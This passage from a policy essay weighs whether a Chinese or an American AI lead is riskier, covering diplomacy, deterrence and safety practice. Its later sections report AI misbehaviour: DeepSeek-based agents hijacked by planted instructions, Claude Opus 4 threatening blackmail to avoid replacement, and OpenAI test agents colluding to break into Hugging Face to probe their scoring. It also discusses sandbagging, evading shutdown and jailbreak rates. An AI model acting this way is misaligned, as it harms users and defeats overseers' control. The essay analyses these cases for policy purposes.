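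Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter post that reprints part of the article and defends it, describes the method in more detail. Kang and his co-authors used computer-assisted text analysis on articles from official publications such as *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. They tracked three phrases, which translate as "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". They found little talk of global leadership. China's stated concerns were its borders, its trade, and its claims to Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang. Nearly all of these concerns date from the nineteenth century or earlier, and the list did not grow as China became richer. If that pattern continued, a China made dominant by AI would want roughly what it wants now.

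Jamie Gruffydd-Jones of the University of Kent objected in a letter to the journal that the data show what China says it wants, which may differ from what it actually wants (Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*). Kang and his co-authors had already pointed out that Chinese primary schools teach the same message, so it must at least be what the government wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones replied that leaders need not believe it themselves. Pekingnology goes further in the paper's defence, arguing that a government which has taught 1.4 billion people to expect peace would suffer politically if it visibly did the opposite. That is probably true of a war of conquest in a distant country, but much less true of Taiwan, which the same schools teach is Chinese.

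The count of phrases also misses many of Beijing's attacks on the United States. Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall, in one of the letters in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), note that Beijing usually makes these attacks through euphemisms, which a search for the country's name doesn't catch. Besides, rising powers have rarely announced that they wanted to dominate anyone. Imperial Japan, for example, spoke of a "co-prosperity sphere" that would free Asia from the West.

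Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, used other documents and reached a very different conclusion. For *The Long Game*, Doshi (2021) relied on memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior Party officials, which he collected from bookshops, libraries and online sellers. He argues that a leading state controls others by forcing them, rewarding them, or persuading them that it has a right to lead. He says a rising power first weakens the leading state's control over it, then builds the same kinds of control over others.

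In Doshi's account, China quietly blunted American power from 1989 to 2008, built up its own position in Asia from 2008 to 2016, and has since tried to do both worldwide. Each phase began after a change in how strong or threatening the United States looked to Beijing. The first followed the Tiananmen Square crackdown, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, the second followed the financial crisis, and the third followed Brexit and Donald Trump's election. The result might include American troops leaving Japan and South Korea, the end of US alliances in Asia, unification with Taiwan and Chinese military bases around the world.

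Kang and Doshi disagree less about conquest than they first appear to. Doshi's book describes how a country can displace a leading power short of war, mostly through influence backed by pressure. His theory still gives a worrying forecast for AI. If China became more assertive when a banking crisis made the United States look weaker, a decisive lead in AI would presumably embolden it much more. Kang's findings suggest that China would still make few demands.

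The evidence since 2020 supports a position between these views. China's demands have changed little, but it has pursued them harder. Doshi and colleagues argue that even if Beijing's goals have stayed the same, its military has become more active and willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown. The countries affected by China's aims therefore have reason to worry even though those aims are limited. Chinese and Indian soldiers killed each other in a border fight in 2020, and Chinese coastguard ships have repeatedly rammed or blocked Philippine boats.

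Taiwan is the clearest case. It governs itself, so taking it by force would end a peaceful outcome, whatever one thinks of China's legal claim. Since August 2022, China has held a series of large exercises around the island. In *Overcoming Hurdles to Cross-Strait Ties*, a commentary from a Shanghai research institute, Shao says Beijing meant them mainly as a response to outside interference, such as American arms sales and the visit by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Some foreign analysts see them as preparation for an invasion. The exercises can serve both purposes, and they threaten force in either case.

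*After annexation*, a paper from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that ruling Taiwan, a rich liberal democracy, by force would create large and lasting problems for China, unlike any it has faced in Hong Kong or Xinjiang. These problems give China a reason not to invade today. A large lead in AI could weaken that reason by making Taiwan easier to conquer and perhaps easier to police afterwards.

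Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official whom Kang and his co-authors quote, expects the Philippines and perhaps Vietnam to come next. There is little direct evidence for this. China has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. It has one acknowledged overseas base, in Djibouti, while the United States has hundreds. It spends almost $300 billion a year on defence, while the United States spent $810 billion in 2023. But a country that cannot easily fight far from home may be peaceful because it has no choice. The United States had a small army and few overseas ambitions in 1890, but by 1900 it had annexed Hawaii and taken the Philippines from Spain.

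Stephen Walt, a Harvard political scientist, argues in *Hedging on Hegemony* (2025) that Beijing would be unwise to try to dominate Asia. He thinks the attempt would probably fail because Asian countries would work together against it, with American help. This seems right for a China of roughly its present strength. It is less reassuring for a China that could disarm any rival, because countries are less likely to join an alliance they expect to be defeated.

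Economic coercion is easier to predict, since China already uses it. It bought less Norwegian salmon after the dissident Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, punished South Korean companies over an American missile-defence system in 2017, and blocked Australian barley, wine and coal in 2020 after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting rare-earth exports, which also cut supplies to other countries, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). Australia found other buyers for most of its goods and kept its policy, but a country that ran its hospitals and power grid on Chinese AI would find it harder to replace its supplier.

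### The same test for the United States

The United States has come closer than any other country to the military dominance that AI might create. It alone had atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union or force the Soviet army out of eastern Europe. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have handed control of atomic energy to an international authority. The Soviet government refused, partly because the plan let the United States keep its bombs until the inspection system was working.

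Some of this restraint came from weakness. According to official figures, the United States had nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. It had few aircraft that could carry them and no confidence that they would stop the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe. Soviet leaders behaved as though they knew this. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin that June. President Truman supplied the city by air and sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The monopoly was much weaker than a decisive strategic advantage, so we can learn little from it about how the United States would behave if it had one.

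The US government did sometimes pressure weaker countries in those years, usually through money. It warned Italians before their 1948 election that a Communist victory would end American aid, while the CIA secretly funded the Communists' opponents. In 1949 it threatened to withhold aid from the Netherlands unless the Dutch gave up their war in Indonesia. But America's allies prospered. Western Europe received about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, and most of its governments wanted the Americans to stay.

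Britain's experience is more relevant to AI. British scientists had worked on the atomic bomb, and in September 1944 President Roosevelt agreed with Winston Churchill that full collaboration should continue after the war. Roosevelt died the following April. In August 1946 Truman signed a law that made the collaboration illegal, and many members of Congress who had voted for it did not know the agreement existed. Britain then built its own bomb. Nobody had planned to deceive the British, but the people in charge had changed, and so had the value of what they were being asked to share.

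More recent American conduct would also fail the peaceful test. The United States overthrew the government of Iraq in 2003 and seized Venezuela's president in January 2026, and Trump has refused to rule out force to take Greenland. China fails by the same standard because it reserves the right to use force against Taiwan. China mainly threatens places it claims as its own, while the United States has used force against governments on several continents but has rarely tried to keep the territory. An Iranian or Venezuelan official could reasonably disagree with a Taiwanese one about which country they would rather see dominant.

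American elections and courts may limit what a president can do with dominance, and China has no equivalent. These checks protect foreigners less than Americans, because foreigners do not vote in American elections. They did not prevent the invasion of Iraq, which Congress authorised.

### Why the approach may be more dangerous than dominance

A dominant country that everyone has accepted may have little reason to fight. The dangerous period comes earlier, when a rival can still stop the country's rise but expects to lose that ability. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The rising state would gladly promise to behave well later, to avoid being attacked while it is still vulnerable, but nobody could enforce the promise once it became dominant. The rival knows this, so it may prefer to fight now, even if both sides would be better off with a promise they could trust.

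Rendall and colleagues give arguments for and against expecting an attack. States have often gone to war to avoid permanently losing a contest for power. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States ran a serious risk of nuclear war over a smaller shift in power than superintelligence might bring. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if a government could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the United States and China might fight over it anyway.

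However, superintelligence does not yet exist, and many officials regard it as science fiction, so they are unlikely to risk their cities to prevent it. Cyberattacks might not stop a large AI programme, and bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power for doing something that looks harmless. Experts on preventive war differ widely on how likely it is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors on *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) at the high end of the range, and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND at the low end.

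History mostly supports the sceptics when the target is a major power. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet nuclear test, US Navy secretary Francis Matthews publicly proposed a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. In 1963 and 1964, American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear programme before its first test, but decided against it. The attacks that took place, such as Israel's on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025, were against countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

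But two things about AI make these precedents less comforting. In the earlier cases, the government considering an attack could live with doing nothing, because it expected deterrence to still work after its rival had the bomb. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage could not rely on deterrence in this way. AI is also harder to measure. Rendall and his co-authors point out that governments can count missiles and aircraft but have only imprecise ways to measure AI, so two governments could each believe that they would win. One of them might not know that it had lost control of its networks to a secret cyberattack. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Estimates of a rival's secret AI could easily be as wrong.

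If AGI takes longer to develop, fear has more time to build and both sides have more chances to make a mistake. Sarah Kreps argues in a chapter that faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. But faster development also leaves less time to negotiate or build defences, and it makes the size of the coming shift more alarming. Slower development is safer only if the two sides use the time to reassure each other.

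The same problem affects plans to spur the West into action. Bland hopes for a new "Sputnik moment", in which a spectacular Chinese success shocks the United States and its allies into working together. Such a shock might bring the allies together, but it would also strongly suggest to Washington that China was about to pull ahead. After the original Sputnik, the United States built up its missile forces, and several years of dangerous crises followed.

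Rendall and his co-authors doubt that China is racing for superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concludes that American-linked actors created almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. They add that China might start racing if it came to believe the story. Fear of being overtaken could then cause the race, even if neither country's aims had changed.

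### How a leader could show restraint

If rivals doubt the leader's promises, the leader needs a way to make them believable. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this. They define "trampling" as using an AI advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as deciding not to trample even when it would be easy. They claim only that a rival might believe a decisive advantage is possible, not that it is.

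They also think it matters little that companies rather than the government build American AI, because the government buys the companies' systems and foreigners may not see much difference between the two. When DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the world's best players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

Patell and Guest give two reasons to doubt a promise. The first is a "power shift", where a penalty that matters today may be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer and stronger. The second is a "type shift", where the government may change because new people take over or because the prospect of great power changes what the existing leaders want. Britain lost access to American atomic research because of a type shift.

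A leader can try to overcome these obstacles by making its promises costly, but whether this works depends on the kind of cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that avoiding a war is worth 20 to any government, and that an aggressive one expects to gain another 100 by dominating its rivals later. To convince others of its good faith, the aggressive government would spend up to 120 now and the restrained one only 20. An aggressive government would therefore make any payment that a restrained one would, so making the payment is not evidence of restraint. The same is true of regular payments that the government has to make whatever it does.

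A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its word works better. The usual example is the damage to a leader's reputation from breaking a public promise. In the invented case, though, that damage would have to be worth more than 100. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy if their own country gained, or that other states could punish a country that no longer needed them. They think some penalty would remain, since ruling the world as a tyrant is less attractive than leading it as an admired and prosperous country.

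They are somewhat more hopeful about deposits that the leader would recover only if it kept its promise. For instance, the leader could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it mistreated another state. This does not depend on anyone feeling shame. But the deposit would have to be enormous, and its holder would have to be beyond the dominant country's reach, which may be impossible by definition.

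The strongest approach, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would remove the option of trampling on other countries. The United States might build AI that lacked the abilities needed to dominate others, or that refused to use such abilities even if its operator asked. A modest version would write respect for national sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how they want their AI to behave. That would signal US intentions even if somebody could later get around it.

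A real guarantee would be much harder. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. China would have to confirm that the known American systems were safe and that there were no secret ones, which might require it to track much of the computing power in the United States. The AI might also help invent an ordinary weapon that worked without it, or help build a successor without the same limits. A rule that passed to every later generation of AI would solve that last problem, but it would make the AI harder to correct, and somebody could use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

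So if China were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it against China, nothing on this list would fully reassure Chinese leaders. More encouragingly, Patell and Guest argue that China is unlikely to be certain. It might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it against China. Reassurance then only has to keep Chinese leaders from becoming so worried that an attack looks sensible, which is much easier than reassuring them fully.

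Suppose, for example, that Chinese leaders are sure that the advantage is possible and that the United States is about to get it. They put the chance of being trampled at 50 per cent. They think an attack on American data centres would halve that chance but carry a 20 per cent risk of nuclear war, which they consider equally bad. The attack removes 25 points of risk and adds 20, so it looks worthwhile. If reassurance lowers the chance of being trampled to 30 per cent, the attack removes only 15 points and no longer makes sense. If the leaders also saw only a 50 per cent chance that the advantage was possible, the danger would fall to 15 per cent and an attack would remove 7.5 points. Leaders do not really decide this way, but the example shows that partial trust can be enough to make an attack not worth the risk.

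Patell and Guest write about the United States, but a leading China would face the same problems. It could point to its long-standing pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and to the peaceful message it teaches at home. It would have more trouble showing that it had no secret AI programme, because its press and courts are less independent. Either country's intentions could also change. American policy towards China can change every four years. Xi may stay in power for a long time, but the CCP has no clear succession plan and nobody can say what the next leader will want.

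### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

On 20 September 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent suggested to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries warn each other about AI incidents, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The Americans kept their controls on chip exports out of the discussion. Xi visited Washington later that week, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. On 26 September, however, both governments said they would set up a channel for talking about AI and hold a dialogue on it in November. Wu reported that they also planned a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

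Bessent described the agenda more fully in a speech on 10 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that the dialogue would cover rapid warnings about serious incidents, assessment of advanced models before deployment, and human control of these models. The two governments also intend to share good testing practices.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This extends a November 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua, China's state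 news agency, reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together so that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

It is unclear how much the Shenzhen understanding commits anyone to. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks. Neither government has defined "major", and a human who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds would still count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to depend on the machine's recommendations. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or of when the two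 sides would negotiate them. An earlier meeting, the first between Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin, produced only an agreement to keep talking about reducing nuclear risks.

Most of this is cheap talk by Patell and Guest's standards, meaning statements that require no sacrifice and so reveal little about intentions. They still see value in regular diplomacy. It creates the meetings and contacts through which governments could negotiate commitments that require more sacrifice, and it lets each side notice if the other's aims begin to change. The incident channel could also prevent a war that would start if one country's AI system caused damage by accident and the other country mistook it for an attack.

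The understanding does not address the fear of being overtaken. On 16 November, three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said after the meeting that the understanding would not affect the competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Seen from Beijing, the United States is offering to discuss accidents while trying to make its own advantage permanent, and China's offers would probably look much the same from Washington if China were ahead.

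### What the middle powers could do

Countries such as Japan, Germany, South Korea, Britain, India and Brazil are unlikely to lead in AI, but some of them control parts of the supply chain that both leaders need. Anthropic names companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands among those that built the democracies' lead in chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. So far these governments have used their position mostly to support American export controls, often after American pressure. Together they could ask for something in return, such as a place in the incident channel or a say in how the leader tests its models. An AI accident would affect them as much as it would the United States or China, and neither country has promised to warn them.

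Using this leverage against the United States would be risky, because most of these countries depend on American protection and ASML's machines contain American parts. The leverage may also be temporary, since a country with much better AI might learn to make the machines itself. If middle powers want to bargain, they should probably do it before anybody is dominant.

They could also avoid relying completely on one supplier. Trump said on 20 November that the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres abroad, KJZZ reported. If he follows through, countries that expected to run American AI on their own soil will have to send their data to the United States, build their own computing centres or turn to China. Anthropic's second scenario suggests that many poorer countries would choose cheap Chinese systems that they could run locally. A model that a government runs on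 its own computers is harder for a foreign state to switch off than one rented over the internet. But the government would still need chips and might not be able to tell whether the model had hidden flaws.

Middle powers that fear coercion can ally against the leader. Walt expects China's neighbours to do this and advises the United States to help them. Bland thinks Europe, Asia and the United States could prevent Chinese dominance by cooperating. Neither writer considers an alliance against a dominant United States, which most of these countries would find much harder to imagine. Europe and Japan might still want enough technology and military strength of their own to refuse an American demand.

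Some countries might go further and build nuclear weapons. South Korea and Japan have the technical ability, and if Fearon is right that even superintelligence could not reliably disarm a nuclear state, nuclear weapons would be the surest protection against either leader. Britain decided to build its own bomb in 1947, after the United States had stopped sharing nuclear research with it. But a country is most vulnerable while it is still building its first weapons, and its neighbours may respond by building their own. A region with several new nuclear powers would also have more ways for war to start by accident while AI was changing the balance of power fastest.

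## Whether the leading country affects the chance of losing control of AI

People could lose control of AI because the leading developers were careless or rushed. Which country leads could affect both. How careful its companies are depends on their habits, their researchers and the rules they work under. How much they rush depends mostly on how far ahead they are and how badly the country in second place wants to avoid losing. A careful country with a close rival might take more risks than a less careful one with a lead of several years.

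Nobody in either country has a reliable method for keeping control of AI. Training rewards an AI system for what it does, as Rendall and colleagues explain, but developers largely do not know why it behaves that way, so good behaviour in training may not continue in use. The best models can also often detect tests, and they sometimes behave differently when they do. A careful developer is more likely to notice trouble but can still miss it.

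### What companies publish about safety

People who argue that a Chinese lead would be riskier usually start with how little Chinese laboratories publish about safety. By Anthropic's count, apparently the latest published, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Many Western companies publish frontier safety policies, which set out what they will do if their models become dangerously capable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a US organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates but no Chinese company.

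The difference is smaller when assessors look at plans for controlling superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies the way American schools grade pupils. These are some of the grades from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December:

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
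| Best grade for any company | C+ | C+ | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | F |

The best American companies are clearly ahead of the Chinese ones overall, but Meta is barely ahead of DeepSeek. No company in either country scored above a D on existential safety, and none had shown a credible plan for preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had since published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. It also found that these frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute considers Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed, but earlier in the year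 Anthropic had dropped its pledge not to train an AI system unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures.

Chinese companies also do some safety work that they do not publish. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese firms signed a set of safety commitments that Carnegie Endowment (2025) found very similar to Western ones. Vincent Chow of the South China Morning Post later reported, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but DeepSeek did not publish the results. Outsiders cannot check a private test, and a company that has made no public promises can ignore a bad result more easily. Jack Clark (2025) told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek, unlike every leading American laboratory, had published no policy requiring it to test its models for dangerous abilities. Clark co-founded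 Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, but METR's list includes no Chinese company, which supports his point.

China also seems to have fewer people thinking about superintelligence. A commenter in the online discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argued that Chinese safety research deals more with factual errors and politically unacceptable answers than with controlling a system smarter than its makers. The commenter asked where the Chinese equivalents of METR were, and whether anyone at a Chinese lab had resigned over safety, as several people at OpenAI have.

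China's AI safety research community is smaller than America's, but it is working on the risk of losing control of AI. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, runs its own tests on models from 15 developers worldwide. Researchers in Shanghai have published a scheme that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones and calls for developers to suspend work on any model in the red zone.

### What the jailbreak tests measure

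The most quoted comparison of Chinese and American AI safety comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI tested models with a common jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025).

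The jailbreak results are strong evidence about misuse but weak evidence about loss of control. The test measures whether a model obeys someone with bad intentions, but loss of control can happen without such a person. A perfectly obedient model would fail the test completely, yet its owner could always switch it off. A model that refused every criminal's request might still resist its own developers.

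CAISI's hijacking test is a little more relevant to loss of control, because it examines cases where a user loses control of an AI agent, though to another person. The test planted malicious instructions in material that agents had to read while working for a user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow these instructions, and in a simulated office they sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

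The figures are also old, and Chinese models have improved. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that GLM-5.2, then the leading Chinese open-weight model, refused most malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. No publicly known hijacking attack worked on it. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits without an openly malicious purpose, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI used different requests for GLM-5.2 and R1-0528, so the results don't give an exact rate of improvement. Chinese developers also haven't all improved equally. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused far fewer requests about weapons of mass destruction than leading American models did.

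Training a model to refuse harmful requests more reliably does not solve the problem created by publishing its weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot switch off the copies. If a dangerous system escaped human control, the inability to switch off copies would matter more than how the system answered questions about explosives. Chinese laboratories publish the weights of more of their best models than American ones do, though Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories have begun to withhold their strongest.

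Tests of honesty are more relevant to control, because a model that misstates its abilities or intentions is harder to supervise. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises Concordia AI's first round of monitoring, in which only the Claude and GPT families always scored above 80 out of 100 for safeguards against misuse. On honesty, only four models from any country scored above 80, and 30 per cent scored below 50. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Chinese companies may therefore be catching up on preventing misuse, where American companies had a clear advantage, while both make little progress on the harder problem of control.

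An experiment that Clark described to Congress supports the same conclusion. Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company, with emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major laboratory had behaved similarly, and concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". The experiment does not support that contrast, since the American models misbehaved too. Clark's better evidence is that American companies look for such behaviour and report it publicly.

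### Rules, secrecy and people who speak up

Neither government has clear rules for preventing loss of control. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety policies and forbids them to punish employees who report violations. Several US federal agencies share the work, but none is clearly responsible for testing models or deciding whether to release them, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A June 2026 executive order began to set up classified testing for cyber risks, but companies do not have to take part. The Asia Society describes a similar problem in China, where ministries, security agencies and the army are all involved.

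Chinese official bodies mention loss of control by name. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in February 2026 a state think tank added deception, self-awareness and loss of control to its safety benchmark, though no company has to pass it. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers a Chinese standards report on AI agents. The standards report proposes limits on how independently agents may act and ways for people to intervene, but it is mostly about nearer-term problems such as data leaks.

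In July 2025, Zheng Nanning, the expert who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, said publicly that self-improving AI could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report that warns of risks to human survival, lists loss of control among the dangers, and proposes cross-border early warning and international emergency procedures. The Chinese government seems to take loss of control seriously enough to study it, but not yet to impose binding rules on its companies.

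The stronger argument against a Chinese lead is that if an AI system did something alarming in a Chinese laboratory, the rest of the world might never hear of it. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19. A Chinese engineer who saw an AI system do something alarming could report it privately to superiors or the Party, but would take a serious risk by going to the press.

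Private warnings work only if officials want to hear them. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, describes how such warnings could fail in a one-party state. Regulators there depend on the central government, local governments and the companies those governments support. A laboratory and its local officials press for a small concession, such as leaving part of a training run out of a report. Another follows, perhaps involving a test in which the model deliberately underperforms. Each concession looks minor, and there is no independent court or newspaper to point out their combined effect.

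A commenter in the online discussion replied that the top laboratories publish little wherever they are, but overstated the similarity by calling the two countries "equally opaque". American companies keep a great deal secret, but their employees leave and talk, and journalists and courts can sometimes uncover the rest.

### Why the Party might keep AI under control

Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, gives the best-known argument on the other side. In a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Shih said the Party is very afraid that somebody abroad or in its own ranks will use AI to usurp its power. He pointed to a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier he expected to be in charge of AI. As Shih retold it, Ding said China should invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing what the brakes were. Shih expected the Party to put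 people in every agency and company that used advanced AI, with orders to stop it if necessary. He was "all but certain" that DeepSeek's headquarters already had someone who could shut it down, because all of China's large internet companies do.

If Shih is right, the worse one thinks of the Party's obsession with power, the more one should trust it to prevent an AI takeover. An American company might keep a suspicious system running because customers were paying for it. A Party official would have less to lose by shutting it down, and a career to lose by letting it grow into a rival centre of power. (The same wish for control makes AI attractive as a tool of repression.)

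But the controls Shih describes are meant for a different danger. When Patel asked what would make the Party shut down an AI, Shih's example was a system that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could remove it. That would be easy to see, but an AI that was quietly copying itself or falsifying test results might produce nothing a censor would object to. Rendall and colleagues add that a superintelligent system would have good reason to prevent a shutdown, since being switched off would defeat almost any goal. It could spread copies over the internet or persuade people to leave it running. An off switch helps only before a system can do this, and only if the people in charge of the switch know what to look for.

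The Party also has ambitions for AI that conflict with its fears. Patel pointed out that after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Chinese technology companies rushed to adopt its models and Xi told industry leaders to speed up. Shih did not dispute this, and expected the government to spend heavily and help DeepSeek find chips. Even if fear of losing power makes an organisation slow to release a technology it does not understand, the organisation may be equally slow to give up one that its rivals are developing.

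Two recent Chinese policies slow AI progress, but probably for reasons other than caution about AI. By June 2026 China was refusing Nvidia's H200 chips, although the United States had lifted its ban on selling them. A government that wanted the most powerful AI as soon as possible would have bought them. Beijing more likely refused them because it wants a Chinese chip industry, which needs customers. The government has also publicised court rulings that protect workers whose employers want to replace them with AI. The rulings make AI less profitable, because a company that must keep its workers pays for both them and the software. They protect jobs and social stability, and have nothing to do with whether anyone can control a superintelligence. Still, both policies show that Beijing will accept slower AI progress for something it cares about more. If it came to fear loss of control as much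 as unemployment, it might slow down for that reason too.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious known case of AI agents escaping their restrictions happened at an American company. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

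Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the incident was much closer to a loss of control than any jailbreak. OpenAI regained control, and the agents were far from superintelligent. But they worked together in large numbers against the wishes of a company with some of the world's most experienced safety researchers.

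An accident like the break-in is likely to happen first at the company with the most capable agents and the chips to run more than a thousand at once. If China led, the first accident would probably happen there, so the break-in is poor evidence that American companies are more careless than Chinese ones. But it does undermine the belief that an American lead is safe because American companies know how to control their systems.

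The response to the attack favours the United States. OpenAI published a technical report and outsiders investigated, so other developers could learn from the details. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The same sequence, particularly the lawsuit, is hard to imagine in China. A Party official posted inside OpenAI to watch for political trouble might not have recognised the attack as a problem.

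### Whether censorship teaches AI to deceive

Some people think Chinese AI is more dangerous because the government makes it hide certain facts. They argue that training a model to give false or evasive accounts of the Tiananmen Square massacre, for example, rewards it for misleading people. The model may become better at deception in general, or more inclined to it. If it later acquired goals of its own, it could deceive its developers to pursue them.

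Chinese models certainly have this training. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American models did. In one audit of DeepSeek, politically sensitive material often appeared in the model's internal reasoning but was left out of the final answer or reworded. This looks like concealment, though an American model that declines to explain how to make methamphetamine also withholds something it could have said. The false narratives are more worrying than the refusals because they leave the user believing something untrue.

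So far, tests have not shown that censorship makes deception worse. In one recent comparison of open models, GLM-5, a Chinese model, had the lowest rate of deception, at 14.5 per cent. The only American models in that test, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, had rates of about 47 and 59 per cent. But a model that rarely deceives may still be good at it. LieCraft, a game in which several AI players have hidden roles, tests that skill. Claude 3.7 deceived best, followed by GPT-4o and then Qwen 2.5, the best Chinese model.

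Neither result is conclusive. The first comparison left out the leading closed American models, and the LieCraft models are now old. The LieCraft ranking may also reflect only general ability, since more capable models are usually better at games. To isolate the effect of censorship, researchers would need to train two copies of the same model, one with political restrictions and one without, and compare their behavior on matters unrelated to politics.

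Some evidence also suggests that the political training has narrow effects. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking is highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. If the training had taught the model to hide things in general, one might expect it to do so in other languages too. The theory is plausible and could still prove right for more capable systems, but no evidence currently supports it.

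### A model of the race

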